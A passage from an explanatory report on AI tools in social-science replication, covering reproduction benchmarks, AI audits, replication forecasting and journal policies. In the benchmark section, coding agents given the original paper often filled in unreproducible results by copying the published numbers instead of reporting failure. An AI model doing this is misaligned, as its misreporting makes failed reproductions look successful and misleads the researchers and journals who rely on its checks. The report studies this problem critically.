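| Average minutes taken by teams that succeeded | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major coding errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor coding errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

People with AI found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could in theory affect the claims under test) as people without it. The reason for this gap will stay relevant for longer than the AI-led results, which mainly show what chatbots could do in 2024.

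One possible reason is that the AI-assisted teams looked less closely. In focus groups held the following spring, they described giving ChatGPT small jobs, such as finding files and writing routine code, while keeping control of the concepts. They found as many data-preparation errors as the human-only teams did, but about 0.6 fewer regression errors per team (p = 0.07), such as control variables that differ from those the article describes. Noticing such a mismatch requires knowing both the article and the code well, and a team that gets summaries from a chatbot may never read the two side by side. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues also suggest that some teams felt less responsible for the result when they shared the work with an AI.

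Among the AI-assisted teams, those that used ChatGPT more found more errors, although the difference could be chance. This fits poorly with the explanation that relying on AI was the problem, since the heaviest users should then have done worst.

A few very good teams may account for much of the gap between the human-only and AI-assisted teams. Human-only teams found a mean of 1.7 major errors, with a standard deviation of 2.6, and those using Stata found significantly more than any other group. Without adjustments for skill, software and event, the gap is only just significant (p = 0.049). The experiment is decent evidence that a 2024 chatbot did not help people find major errors, but weaker evidence that it hindered them.

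People did not do well either. Even with the data, the code and most of a working day, the average team of researchers missed 85% of the coding errors that the organisers already knew about. The study's estimates imply that human-only teams missed about 78%, AI-assisted teams 82% and AI-led teams 93%. An AI checker therefore doesn't have to be very good to improve on what people can do in a day.

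### What agents could do by 2026

CORE-Bench, introduced in 2024, tests whether AI can reproduce published results. The best agent at the time solved 19% of its hardest tasks. Coding agents have since improved greatly. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. Running the original code would produce the requested result in all but ten tasks, for which the necessary data were missing. The researchers removed titles, names and other identifying details from the files.

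Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, solved 93.4% of the tasks and answered every question correctly for 78.0% of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, solved 62.1% of the tasks and answered every question correctly for 35.8% of the papers. Claude Code repaired every package that did not run at first. Codex gave no answer to 17.8% of the tasks. Newer models have since replaced both models.

These figures overstate how well the agents would do on ordinary papers. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues included only results that came out identically when people ran the code three times, so they tested the agents on packages known to work.

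The ten impossible tasks tested whether an agent would report that it could not reproduce a result. The researchers repeated the whole test with the original paper included, and again with the paper and a prompt asking for the defensible analysis closest to the published one.

| What the agent received | Claude Code, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, all tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
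|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93.4% | 100% | 62.1% | 100% |
| Code, data and paper | 94.5% | 63% | 65.4% | 90% |
| Code, data, paper and the confirmatory prompt | 94.1% | 70% | 74.1% | 60% |

When the agents failed the impossible tasks, they tended to take the missing numbers from the paper. For Claude Code, the drop came from having the paper, and the confirmatory prompt, which Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues emphasise, added nothing. For Codex, the prompt caused most of the drop. Each percentage for the impossible tasks comes from only 30 answers, so the difference between 63% and 70% means little.

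This is a serious weakness in an auditor, because anyone checking a paper will naturally give it to the agent. On the social science part of CORE-Bench, both agents scored 100% when they could see titles and authors, but 89% and 76% when they could not. Journals could reduce the problem by having an agent run the code without the paper and a separate program compare the output with the published numbers.

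Agents can also reanalyse data without the original code. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data, one main claim and the text from each of 180 papers in the SCORE programme, and had it write an analysis five times for each paper. They call this a test of reproducibility, but it is closer to a test of robustness because the model chose its own analysis. The model produced usable estimates for 169 papers. It reached the original conclusion for 80% of these, but came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect size for only 24%. For some papers the original data were unavailable and the model analysed data from a replication instead, which lowers the agreement.

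Human analysts had already reanalysed 82 of the papers. On these, the model reached the published conclusion 95% of the time, compared with 83% for the human analysts. It came within 0.05 of the original effect size 40% of the time, compared with 28% for the human analysts. This higher agreement does not make the model more accurate, because it was told to test the specific claim while the human analysts were free to take different approaches, and because a checker that agrees with papers too readily will miss problems.

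The model matched the original effect size about as often when it read only the abstract (22%) as when it read the full paper (24%), and asking for a supportive or a sceptical review made little difference. It probably built its analysis from the claim and the structure of the dataset, and made limited use of the paper's description of its methods. Anyone using a model to check for departures from the methods section would have to ask for that comparison explicitly.

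### From a discrepancy to an error

*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) reports the largest check so far, in which an LLM workflow was run on 4,452 economics replication packages from five leading journals. By comparison, *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur and 375 co-authors, 2026) covers 110 articles checked by hand. Schwartz worked on the LLM project as a contractor for Anthropic, which did not endorse the results.

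The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, or 78%. An economics paper with its appendix can report hundreds of numbers, and one mismatch is enough for a flag, so this doesn't show that 78% of leading economics papers contain serious errors. If each article reported 500 numbers and 99.7% of all numbers reproduced, about 78% of articles would still have at least one mismatch, assuming mismatches occurred independently.

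A mismatch can also have innocent causes. A newer version of a statistics program may handle missing values differently. A simulation gives slightly different results each time unless the author set a fixed random seed. The authors may have updated the data or code after publication, or the AI agent may have run the wrong script. Even a real mistake may be only a mistyped digit in an appendix table. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* describes a system that finds mismatches but does not explain them. Its reports are meant to start a conversation with the authors.

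Schwartz and colleagues also tested how much results depend on single observations. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing one unit, such as a person or a country, changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. An estimate close to zero can easily change by that much. Suppose 400 people's scores rise by an average of 0.01 after a treatment, with a standard error of 0.10. Removing one person whose change is three standard deviations from the average moves the estimate by about 0.015, or 150%, but the finding is still "no clear effect". The test is valuable when the estimate is a paper's main result. Schwartz and colleagues say their workflow does not aim to evaluate articles, and they are still improving it.

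Agents also make mistakes. In nine of the runs by Holtdirk and colleagues, the model reported a statistic from one kind of test as though it came from another, which produced an effect size of about 40,000 standard deviations. The researchers caught the error because they had planned to inspect implausible values. A similar mistake that turned an effect of 0.2 into 0.4 could have gone unnoticed.

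Few studies have measured how often reported errors are false alarms. The 2024 experiment did, and its estimates imply that roughly half of the errors reported by AI-led teams were not real, compared with about a fifth for human-only teams. The number of false reports per team did not differ significantly between the groups, but AI-led teams found few real errors, so false alarms made up a larger share of their reports.

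The benchmark by Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how often a more recent agent would report false discrepancies. People had confirmed that the results in the answerable tasks reproduce, so a wrong answer from the agent would look like a discrepancy when there was none. Claude Code got at least one answer wrong for 22% of papers, with about four tasks per paper. At that error rate, an agent that checked 100 numbers per paper would report a false discrepancy in nearly every paper unless its findings were verified.

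Whether such error rates are acceptable depends on how people use the flags. Suppose 10 of 100 papers have a serious coding error, and an agent flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest. It flags 8 papers with an error and 18 without, so only 31% of its flags are correct. This would still be a useful screen for a journal, because a specialist would check 26 papers instead of 100 and find 8 of the 10 errors. But a blogger who listed all 26 papers as flawed would wrongly accuse 18 sets of authors. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 to reproduce a study at ten leading economics journals, while Holtdirk and colleagues capped spending on each run of their model at $5.

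### The audit of Saez and Zucman

In October 2026, an anonymous website published *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*. Saez and Zucman are economists at the University of California, Berkeley, whose work on inequality and wealth taxes is politically contentious. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) linked to the audit on 28 October, shortly before the US midterm elections, in a post with the same title on his blog Marginal Revolution. Elon Musk then amplified it.

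The audit covered 138 papers. For each, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra separately recomputed the main numbers, checked whether cited sources supported the claims, and questioned the assumptions. A third agent tried to refute every problem they reported, discarded those it refuted, and added any it found that both models had missed. The audit lists 2,035 problems, 147 of them rated serious enough to change a headline number. It reports that 69% of the papers have at least one.

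Some of these problems are specific enough for readers to check easily against the papers involved. One working paper estimates that a minimum tax on Britain's richest households would raise about £10 billion. According to the audit, the paper assumes that everyone worth over £100 million already pays 0.2% of their wealth in tax, whereas the study it cites assumes 1.2% for those worth up to £1 billion. With the cited study's figures, the tax would raise about £8 billion.

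Other entries are disagreements about method. The audit lists an objection to another paper's assumption that shareholders pay the whole corporate tax, whereas government agencies assume that workers and other investors pay part of it. Economists have long argued about who bears this tax, and rerunning the code cannot settle the question. The total of 2,035 is hard to interpret because it combines such disputes with arithmetic mistakes.

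Of the 722 major and moderate problems with a clear direction, 703 (97%) make the paper's claim look stronger than it should be. This would be expected if the authors had consistently made choices that favoured their conclusions, but the grading could also produce much of the imbalance by itself, because the audit graded problems by how far they undermine the headline claim. A mistake that made inequality look smaller than it is would not undermine a paper arguing that inequality is large. The audit also didn't examine other economists' papers in the same way, so nobody can tell whether 69% is unusual. The workflow run by Schwartz and colleagues, which used a looser standard, flagged 78% of articles in leading journals.

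Zucman called the promotion of the audit a hit job and Cowen a "merchant of doubt", a phrase for people who deny established harms such as those of smoking. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) quotes his further reply that other researchers have long scrutinised the work, that the code and data are public, and that "this is how science operates". This does not answer the individual criticisms. Peer review misses many errors, and publishing data helps only if somebody checks them. But Zucman's complaint about unequal standards was fair, because the audit was released without its data or code.

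The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. saw the episode as the start of a "replication revolution". In the passages Kelkar quotes, he argues that checking published research independently now takes far less time and far fewer resources. He had used Claude to replicate and update one of his own papers from 1999, and found that parts of the task still needed an expert's judgement. He also argued that replicators must open their own work to the scrutiny they apply to others, and that the anonymous auditor's failure to do so was reason enough to ignore the audit.

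Kelkar, who also works at Berkeley, is less hopeful. He thinks easier checking will help science when critics and authors cooperate, but that hostile disputes will produce more papers and replications than anyone can sort through, and lower public trust. In his view, the dispute between Cowen and Zucman achieved nothing.

That last judgement seems too strong, since a claim like the one about the British tax estimate can be checked whoever made it. Kelkar's broader worry is more convincing. Scientists who rated AI criticisms of *Nature*-family papers judged 14% to 18% of them wrong. At that rate, about 285 to 370 of the 2,035 problems would be mistaken. The third agent should have removed some of these, but the authors would still need to go through the whole list to find the rest. Answering accusations still takes authors time, even though AI has made them much easier to produce.

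Audits like this also give researchers a reason to withhold data and code. The auditor could recompute these papers' numbers because Saez and Zucman share theirs, and an economist who shares nothing is safer from such an audit. If hostile audits become common, some researchers will be more careful, and others will share less where journals allow it.

### Fishing for a failure

The slides *Replication reflections* use the term "negative fishing" for a reanalysis with no preregistered plan and many possible choices, in which the critic can keep trying analyses until the finding disappears. This is p-hacking in reverse, and an AI agent that can fit 100 models in 15 minutes makes it easy.

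SCORE had analysts reanalyse 100 published claims, and for 66 of them at least one analyst did not reach the published conclusion. This suggests that a critic who ran five reanalyses of each claim and reported only the least favourable could challenge about two thirds of the literature, including many findings that most analysts would support.

The slides propose that critics justify a new analysis before seeing its results. The strongest justification is that the new method would perform better than the original even if all the original authors' assumptions were true. Failing that, the critic can show that the method works well under both those assumptions and other plausible ones. If it works better only under the critic's own assumptions, the critic has to argue that those are more plausible. Readers can assess these arguments without knowing whether the new result supports the paper,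 which is harder when a critic reports only that the finding "fell apart" in a different regression.

### What the files do not contain

An agent that checks a replication package starts with the data the authors supplied. Suppose a researcher tests a new teaching method in one class and the old method in another, with different teachers. Even if the data are accurate and the code has no errors, the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the teacher. An agent might notice this by reading the paper, as a good reviewer would, but not by running the code.

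Published data and code also do not normally show whether AI wrote the survey answers, whether researchers tried many labelling prompts before choosing one, or whether they left experiments unreported. The files can contain clues to fabrication, as the spreadsheet in the deadlines study did, but none of the studies in this section tested whether AI agents would notice them.

Many papers don't come with usable data and code. If only a fifth do, as in SCORE, an AI agent that caught 80% of the coding errors in those papers would catch only about 16% of all coding errors.

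A clean result can also mislead. The philosopher Lee (2026) warns in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* that scientists have a history of taking markers of credibility out of context and using them for unsuitable purposes, and that AI tools for evaluating research are especially prone to this misuse. A label saying that an agent reproduced a paper means that the code gives the published numbers, but readers and funders may take it to mean that the finding is true. Holtdirk and colleagues add that authors might write papers that pass automated checks without improving the research.

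A hypothetical example shows how much checking by AI agents could raise the replication rate. Suppose 49 of 100 papers would replicate, as in SCORE, and that 10 of the other 51 owe their main result to a coding error. If agents found all ten and journals retracted them, 49 of the remaining 90 would replicate, or 54%. If agents could open the data and code for only a fifth of the papers, they would find two of the ten, and the rate would be 50%. Nobody knows how many such papers there are, and trying alternative analyses might expose other doubtful findings. But in SCORE, a result's robustness was a poor predictor of whether it would replicate, so most findings that fail with new data would probably pass an agent's check of the old data.

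## New data as the test of a finding

Checks of a paper, its data and its code can find flaws in a study, but only new data can show whether the finding appears again. When there is no effect, a researcher who preregisters a single test and runs it correctly will still get a significant result 5% of the time, and nobody will find anything wrong with the paper or its files.

A careless study can also report something true. Psychologists have shown many times that people remember a text better after testing themselves on it than after rereading it. A student could run a small experiment on this, try three ways of excluding slow readers and report only the one that reached significance. That would be p-hacking, but a large replication would very probably succeed.

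Catching flaws may therefore raise the replication rate less than expected. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 of 100 published papers are flawed, and that 35% of the flawed papers and 60% of the sound ones would replicate. The overall rate would be 50%. If reviewers caught every flawed paper, the rate would rise only to 60%, and 14 of the 40 rejected papers would have reported findings that replicate. If LLMs instead doubled the number of flawed papers, the rate would fall to 46%. It would fall to 39% if only 10% of the extra papers replicated, as might happen if an agent had searched noise for findings. A large increase in flawed papers could therefore have a small effect on the replication rate.

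SCORE's results are consistent with this. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) found pairwise correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 between its measures of reproducibility, robustness and replicability. Among disciplines, economics had the lowest replication rate but nearly the highest reproducibility (70%), while education had the highest replication rate but the lowest reproducibility (25%). The samples within disciplines were small.

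A replication with new data can miss a real effect. A successful one can also repeat the original mistake, as Tyner and colleagues warn in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. If a survey finds that people who read horoscopes are lonelier, and the researchers conclude that horoscopes cause loneliness, a second survey will probably find the same correlation and appear to support the same unjustified conclusion.

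### Predicting which findings will replicate

Replications are slow, so it would be very useful to forecast reliably which findings will hold up. Adam Russell, who devised SCORE at DARPA, hoped AI could do this. The New York Times (2026) describes his idea as "a kind of credit score for science".

People can predict fairly well whether a published finding will replicate. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, collected predictions for 3,000 papers. Some participants answered surveys and traded contracts whose value depended on whether a replication succeeded, so the market price served as a forecast. Others discussed the claims in groups, and the researchers combined their estimates. Across 37 replications, the market forecasts were right 73% of the time and the group forecasts 68%, while guessing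 would be right about half the time. With 37 cases the margin of error is roughly 14 points either way, but The New York Times reports a similar figure, about three quarters, across 132 replications.

The programme's AI systems did worse. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* (Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026) describes three, which used methods such as simulated markets and knowledge graphs. Their scores had roughly the same distribution as human judgements but did not distinguish findings that replicated from those that failed.

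Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, had people and software trade in the same market. The software was trained on 402 earlier replications, using 41 features of each paper, including its statistics, authors and journal. The people received the full paper and $25 to trade with. On 30 SCORE findings, the mixed markets mostly matched or beat software-only markets, except in marketing and education. Five findings per field are too few to tell where people help.

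Software of this kind also learns from papers written before LLMs. If weak papers had recognisable features that authors can now remove with an LLM, forecasts based on those features will become less accurate.

The Center for Open Science ran the largest open test of automated forecasts, a competition in three rounds. Teams could use any automated method, including LLMs (Center for Open Science, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, 2025). They received each claim with its key statistics and some details of the article, and estimated the probability that the claim would replicate.

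The Center marked the teams with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where a successful replication counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the finding replicates and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A team that gives 0.8 to four findings, three of which replicate, scores 0.19 on average. If only two replicate, it scores 0.34. Someone who knows nothing can score 0.25 by answering 0.5 every time, so a team has to beat 0.25 to show that its forecasts contain useful information.

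| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replicated, top-rated fifth of claims | Replicated, bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 0 | 4 points more than the bottom fifth | |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 8 | 61% | 29% |

In the first round, every team scored better than random numbers, which would score about 0.33, but worse than a constant prediction of 0.5. The teams then received the first round's outcomes to learn from, and their predictions improved. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a paper on the first two rounds, reports a median accuracy of 51% in the first and 63% in the second. The Center for Open Science said after the second round that models would need to consistently score below 0.20 before automated prediction could be a workable way to evaluate research.

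They moved away from that target in the third round. In *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a post on the results, Tyner thinks the main problem was overconfidence, since the claims that teams rated most likely to replicate did not replicate nearly as often as forecast. One possible reason is that these claims came from a separate project on health behaviour, where the lessons of earlier replications may not have applied as well.

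Even these results slightly overstate how well the teams did, because they count only each team's best set of predictions, which nobody could identify until the outcomes were known. The third round's percentages also depend on few findings, since all 15 teams rated the same 41 claims, and a fifth of 41 is about eight.

Forecasts of this quality can help decide which findings to replicate. Suppose that 50 of 100 findings would replicate, and a funder can afford to retest 20. At the third round's rates, retesting the 20 with the lowest ratings would expose about 14 failures, compared with about ten if the 20 were chosen at random. But the forecasts are a poor reason to reject papers. If journals rejected those 20, the replication rate would rise only from 50% among all 100 findings to 55% among the remaining 80, and about six of the rejected findings would have replicated.

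SCORE's outcomes are now public, so newer LLMs may have been trained on them. To find out whether current models forecast better, researchers will need replications that nobody has published yet.

### Why replication may fall behind

Ryan Briggs, a political scientist at the University of Guelph, expects this dependence on new data to become a general problem. In *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research, Adjudication and Attention Will Become the Bottlenecks*, he divides the assessment of a claim into three questions: whether it is coherent, whether the researchers tested it properly, and whether the result would be similar with new data. The first two mostly involve working with existing information, and Briggs expects AI to do most of that soon. The third requires new observations. The number of plausible-looking papers therefore grows as AI improves, while the number of direct replications grows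 only with data collection. He predicts that researchers will cite a growing number of findings that nobody has retested.

Briggs has two other reasons for expecting AI to make claims harder to assess in the near term. When a study took months, readers could tell that the author thought the idea was worth checking. An author who can generate theories and run many analyses with little effort may publish a paper that fits its data well but does not reflect the author's best guess about the world. He also thinks journals will keep selecting significant results.

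Unlike Comerford, Briggs expects much of the new research to be good. If output doubles and the number of replications stays the same, the proportion of findings that anyone has retested halves, even if the new papers are as sound as the old ones. He argues that researchers will therefore know less about the findings they use, though those findings may be no less likely to replicate.

The need to collect new data also limits replication less in some fields than in others. SCORE's replicators succeeded about as often with existing data (51%) as with data they collected themselves (48%). Briggs himself expects AI to retest claims based on regular surveys cheaply with each new wave. That would help most in education and sociology, where SCORE's replicators mostly used existing data. In psychology and business they mostly had to collect their own, so the argument is strongest for the experiments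 at the centre of the replication crisis.

### What new data cost and what AI can save

Time and money limited which papers SCORE's replicators could attempt, and they did not finish 34 of the 198 that they started on.

Much of the expense comes from sample size. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a study needs about 125 participants if the correlation is 0.25, the median in SCORE's original papers, and about 780 if it is 0.10, the median in the replications. A replicator who plans for the smaller effect, in case the published one is exaggerated, therefore has to recruit about six times as many people.

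AI can do much of the remaining work. For *ReplicatorBench* (2026), Nguyen, Soós and colleagues had AI agents work through 39 SCORE replications. An agent had to extract the method from the paper, search the web for new data, write a preregistration, run the analysis and decide whether the result met the criteria for success. The agents designed and ran analyses well but struggled to find new data. In 19 of the 39 cases, the original study was an experiment that had to be run again to produce new data, so the researchers gave the agents data that human replicators had collected. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, are now old, and current ones are probably better at searching, but repeating an experiment still requires recruiting new participants.

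How much AI saves overall depends on how much participants cost. In the invented example below, a replication needs 780 participants and 60 hours of a researcher's time at $50 an hour, and AI cuts the 60 hours to 15.

| Type of study | Participants | Researcher's time | Researcher's time with AI | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online survey, $3 a person | $2,340 | $3,000 | $750 | 42% |
| Laboratory session, $25 a person | $19,500 | $3,000 | $750 | 10% |

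AI saves a larger share of a replication's cost when the data are already cheap to collect, but these are also the studies in which respondents can most easily have an LLM write their answers. Replicators who stop trusting online panels will have to pay for more expensive samples. Simulated participants can't replace real ones because they provide no new observations of people. A replication of a study that followed children for five years must also follow children for that long.

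Governments could pay for many more replications. Buck, who has long argued for funding them, proposes that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and National Science Foundation spend at least a thousandth of their combined budget of nearly $60 billion on replication. He thinks even $50 million a year would be transformative. That money would be spread across all the sciences, but a fifth of it would pay for about 440 laboratory replications like those in the table each year.

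Money would not remove every obstacle, because researchers get little credit for replications. The New York Times gives an example from computer science, where a journal rejected Melanie Mitchell's failed replication of an AI paper for lacking novelty. The NIH plans to award grants for replicating key ideas and to start a journal for the results. Jeremy Berg, a former director of an NIH institute, doubts that more opportunities to publish replications will be enough to make universities value them in hiring.

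### What happens to findings that fail

A replication is worth more if people change course when it fails. IFP, a US think tank, estimates the return on a replication from four things: the chance that it overturns the finding, the attention the finding would otherwise receive, the share of that attention a failure would prevent, and the cost relative to a new study. Suppose a finding has a 50% chance of failing and would otherwise inspire 20 further studies. If a failure prevented half of them, the replication would save five studies on average. If it prevented only 5%, the replication would save half a study on average, so it would not be worth running on those grounds if it cost as much as a new study.

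The evidence from psychology is closer to the second case. Paul von Hippel (2022) followed citations to 98 articles from 2008 that the Open Science Collaboration had tried to replicate. Failed replications reduced citations by only 5% to 9% compared with successful ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited the replication. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) found that after a finding failed to replicate, only 12% of later citations acknowledged the failure. The Open Science Collaboration reported all its results in a single article, which probably made individual failures easy to miss.

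Findings that fail to replicate also remain in the literature that LLMs learn from and search. Chauhan (2026) argues in *Dead Science Walking* that AI systems that generate hypotheses will build on them. Chauhan measures the problem as the share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that replicate. For psychology this is 92% minus 36%, or 56 percentage points. SCORE's figures, 89.6% and 49.3%, give a gap of about 40 points.

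Chauhan argues that the bias grows in three stages. A search for evidence on a hypothesis mostly returns papers that support it, the model turns them into a confident summary, and an automated reviewer then rewards the proposal for being fluent and well supported. Chauhan estimates that the stages together multiply the bias by 2.18, but this figure is the product of three assumed numbers (1.4, 1.3 and 1.2), so only the direction of the effect deserves much weight.

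The main example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource that can run out. In 2016, a large replication across many laboratories found little support for it. If an AI system asked for ways to improve self-control retrieved only the earlier papers, it could propose a new intervention based on the theory without fabricating anything.

This could lower replicability even if every later study were flawless. In the first section's example, 25 of 100 hypotheses were true, and 23% of the significant results were false. If building on failed findings reduced the number of true hypotheses to 15, with the same 50% power and 5% error rate, 36% of the significant results would be false.

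No study has yet measured whether this happens in behavioural science, and Chauhan presents it as a risk. The closest evidence is on how chatbots handle retracted papers. In one study that Chauhan cites, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 assessments of 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised other concerns, and never mentioned the retractions or concerns. That model is small and old, and a current system that searches the web would do better. It would almost certainly find the famous ego depletion replication. The risk is greater for obscure findings, because a system that followed the citations to one would seldom come across a paper that mentioned the failed replication.

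## What journals can require

Journals can decide what authors must show and when, although they cannot wait for new data on every finding they publish. Several behavioural journals tightened their rules in 2025 and 2026. *Psychological Science* requires a Research Transparency Statement in each manuscript, and its *Submission Guidelines* describe a transparency check and a reproducibility check by specialist editors. *Psychological Research*, which publishes experimental work, requires authors to calculate in advance how many participants they need, and has added Registered Reports and Registered Replications as article types. Strobach and Pazhoohi (2026), in *Current developments of Psychological Research and the use of AI*, write that the journal wants more replications because reviewers often cannot detect fabricated results.

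### Data and code with an editorial check

When authors must share data and code, other people can find coding errors, misreported numbers and sometimes fabrication. Journals differ on when authors must submit these files. ISPP's *POPS Author Guidelines* (2025), which apply to the journal *Political Psychology*, require study materials at first submission but raw data and analysis scripts only with a revision. This saves work for authors whose papers the journal rejects, but first-round reviewers must judge the paper without the data or scripts. Since October 2026, Studia Psychologica's *Data Sharing Policy* (2026) has asked for datasets with every new submission "whenever possible". OBHDP, a journal on organisational behaviour and decision-making, adopted the second level of a widely used set of transparency standards in January 2025. It also requires authors to preregister any new study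 they run during revision.

Sharing data and code achieves little without a check. *Assessing computational reproducibility in Behavior Research Methods* (2024) found that the data and code published with that journal's articles were rarely enough to reproduce the results. Reproducibility is much higher in economics and political science journals that require sharing, where Brodeur and his co-authors could reproduce more than 85% of published claims.

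Mandatory sharing seems to do less for robustness. In the same study, 72% of significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction under other reasonable analyses, close to the 74% of SCORE reanalyses that reached the original conclusion. This comparison is rough because the two projects measured robustness differently. Brodeur and his co-authors also found no relation between a paper's robustness and the availability of its data. Only about 30% of the papers came with the raw data and cleaning code, so most choices made before the final dataset could not be seen.

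Checks also cost money. *Management Science* introduced a $79 submission fee in August 2025 to pay for its reproducibility work. If the journal accepts 8% of submissions, the fee brings in nearly $1,000 for each accepted paper. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) proposes a cheaper method, in which authors run their code in a sealed part of a processor that signs a record of the code, the data and the output. This would cost less than $2 per accepted paper. But the signed record proves only that the code gives the published numbers, so someone still has to read the code for mistakes.

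AI agents make this measure much more practical, because they can do most of the routine checking. They also make it easier for authors to supply tidy code that runs the first time, even when the analysis is p-hacked or the data are invented. Psychologists also need somewhere to store the files. According to the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS, 2026), the Center for Open Science is phasing out OSF Projects, which many of them use to share data, code and materials.

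### Preregistration when an agent can search first

Preregistration is meant to expose p-hacking and HARKing. *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2024) uses a mathematical model to explain why it should work. In the model, a researcher reports some statistics to an editor, who cannot tell which ones the researcher left out. If the researcher files a plan before seeing the data, the editor can compare the paper with it and assume the worst about anything missing. For example, if the plan names three outcomes and the paper reports two, the editor should treat the third as a failure.

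Preregistration works only if the researcher files the plan before seeing the data. With an existing survey, a researcher can have an agent fit 100 models, pick the strongest result and then file a plan that predicts it. The registry's date will be genuine and the paper will follow the plan exactly. This usually fails if the data have not been collected yet, because a false finding from an old dataset has only a 5% chance of reaching significance in a new one. Editors therefore need evidence of when the data were collected, such as a survey company's recruitment records. When an LLM labels the data, researchers can commit to using a model that has not been released yet, as described earlier.

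A researcher can also file many plans and mention only one. If 20 preregistered studies test false hypotheses, there is a 64% chance that at least one gives a significant result, and a paper reporting only that study will look flawless. Running 20 studies with new participants is expensive, but filing 20 plans for a public dataset now costs almost nothing. Journals could ask authors to list every plan they have filed for a dataset, though editors would struggle to find any they left out.

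Agents can also make preregistration stricter. In the audit of *Psychological Science*, fewer than half of the plans specified how the authors would clean their data. An agent can write the complete analysis script in advance and test it on simulated data, which leaves the researcher fewer choices later.

Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, warns journals against using preregistration as an automatic test of quality. She accepts basic integrity checks, such as whether the stated results reproduce and the references exist, but thinks the theory behind many other markers of credibility is incomplete or contested. Her concern applies here because an automatic filter would penalise an openly exploratory study and pass a preregistered plan that someone wrote after an AI agent had already searched the data.

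### Registered Reports

In a Registered Report, reviewers assess the question and the methods before the researchers collect the data. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. Researchers then have much less reason to p-hack, and journals cannot select for significant results. Reviewers can also correct a poor design before the study is run.

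The best-known evidence comes from Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), who compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the Registered Reports. Like the share of significant claims in SCORE's papers, the 96% is too high for honest testing to explain. At 80% power, researchers would see a rate of 44% if about half of their hypotheses were true.

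Of the 71 Registered Reports, 41 were replications, which often fail. But the other 30 had a success rate of only 50%, so replications do not explain most of the gap between the formats. Authors may choose Registered Reports for ideas they doubt, which would also lower the success rate. Soderberg and colleagues (2021) had 353 researchers assess Registered Reports and comparable ordinary papers. The researchers rated the Registered Reports clearly higher for rigour of methods and analysis, and about the same for novelty. Neither study randomly assigned papers to a format, and careful researchers may be more likely to choose Registered Reports.

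Registered Reports are less vulnerable to AI agents than ordinary preregistration is, because the journal agrees to publish the study even if the result is null. They still depend on the data being new. They also don't stop survey participants from using an LLM, though reviewers can ask for better safeguards before the study starts.

The greatest difficulty may be the workload for reviewers. An ordinary submission requires data, but a Registered Report begins with a study plan, and an LLM can help someone write a plausible one in an afternoon. Reviewers then have to read both the plan and, later, the finished paper. If Registered Reports became popular with people who need publications quickly, journals could receive many plans for studies that nobody would otherwise have run. Journals are still encouraging the format. Besides *Psychological Research*, *Advances in Psychological Science Open*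 includes Registered Reports among the article types in its *Submission Guidelines*.

### Why a fixed list of robustness checks loses its value

Many papers that use existing data include a few robustness checks, which readers have trusted partly because they took effort. In a 2026 working paper, Nic Fishman, a statistician at Harvard, and Gabriel Sekeres, an economist at Cornell, model what happens when that effort disappears:

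1. A journal announces how many favourable checks a paper must show.
2. A researcher tries one analysis after another, each at a cost, and stops when another try is no longer worth it.
3. The researcher submits the favourable results and leaves out the others, which the editor cannot see.
4. The editor applies the announced rule.

As the cost per analysis falls, the researcher tries more of them. A simplified version by Sekeres, in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, shows how this affects the evidence. Suppose that a quarter of hypotheses are true, and that an analysis gives a favourable result 50% of the time for a true hypothesis and 5% of the time for a false one. The journal asks for five favourable checks. If the analyses are independent of each other, the results are:

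| Analyses the researcher tries | Chance that a false hypothesis qualifies | False share of qualifying papers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | under 0.01% | under 0.1% |
| 50 | 10% | 24% |
| 100 | 56% | 63% |
| 200 | 97% | 74% |

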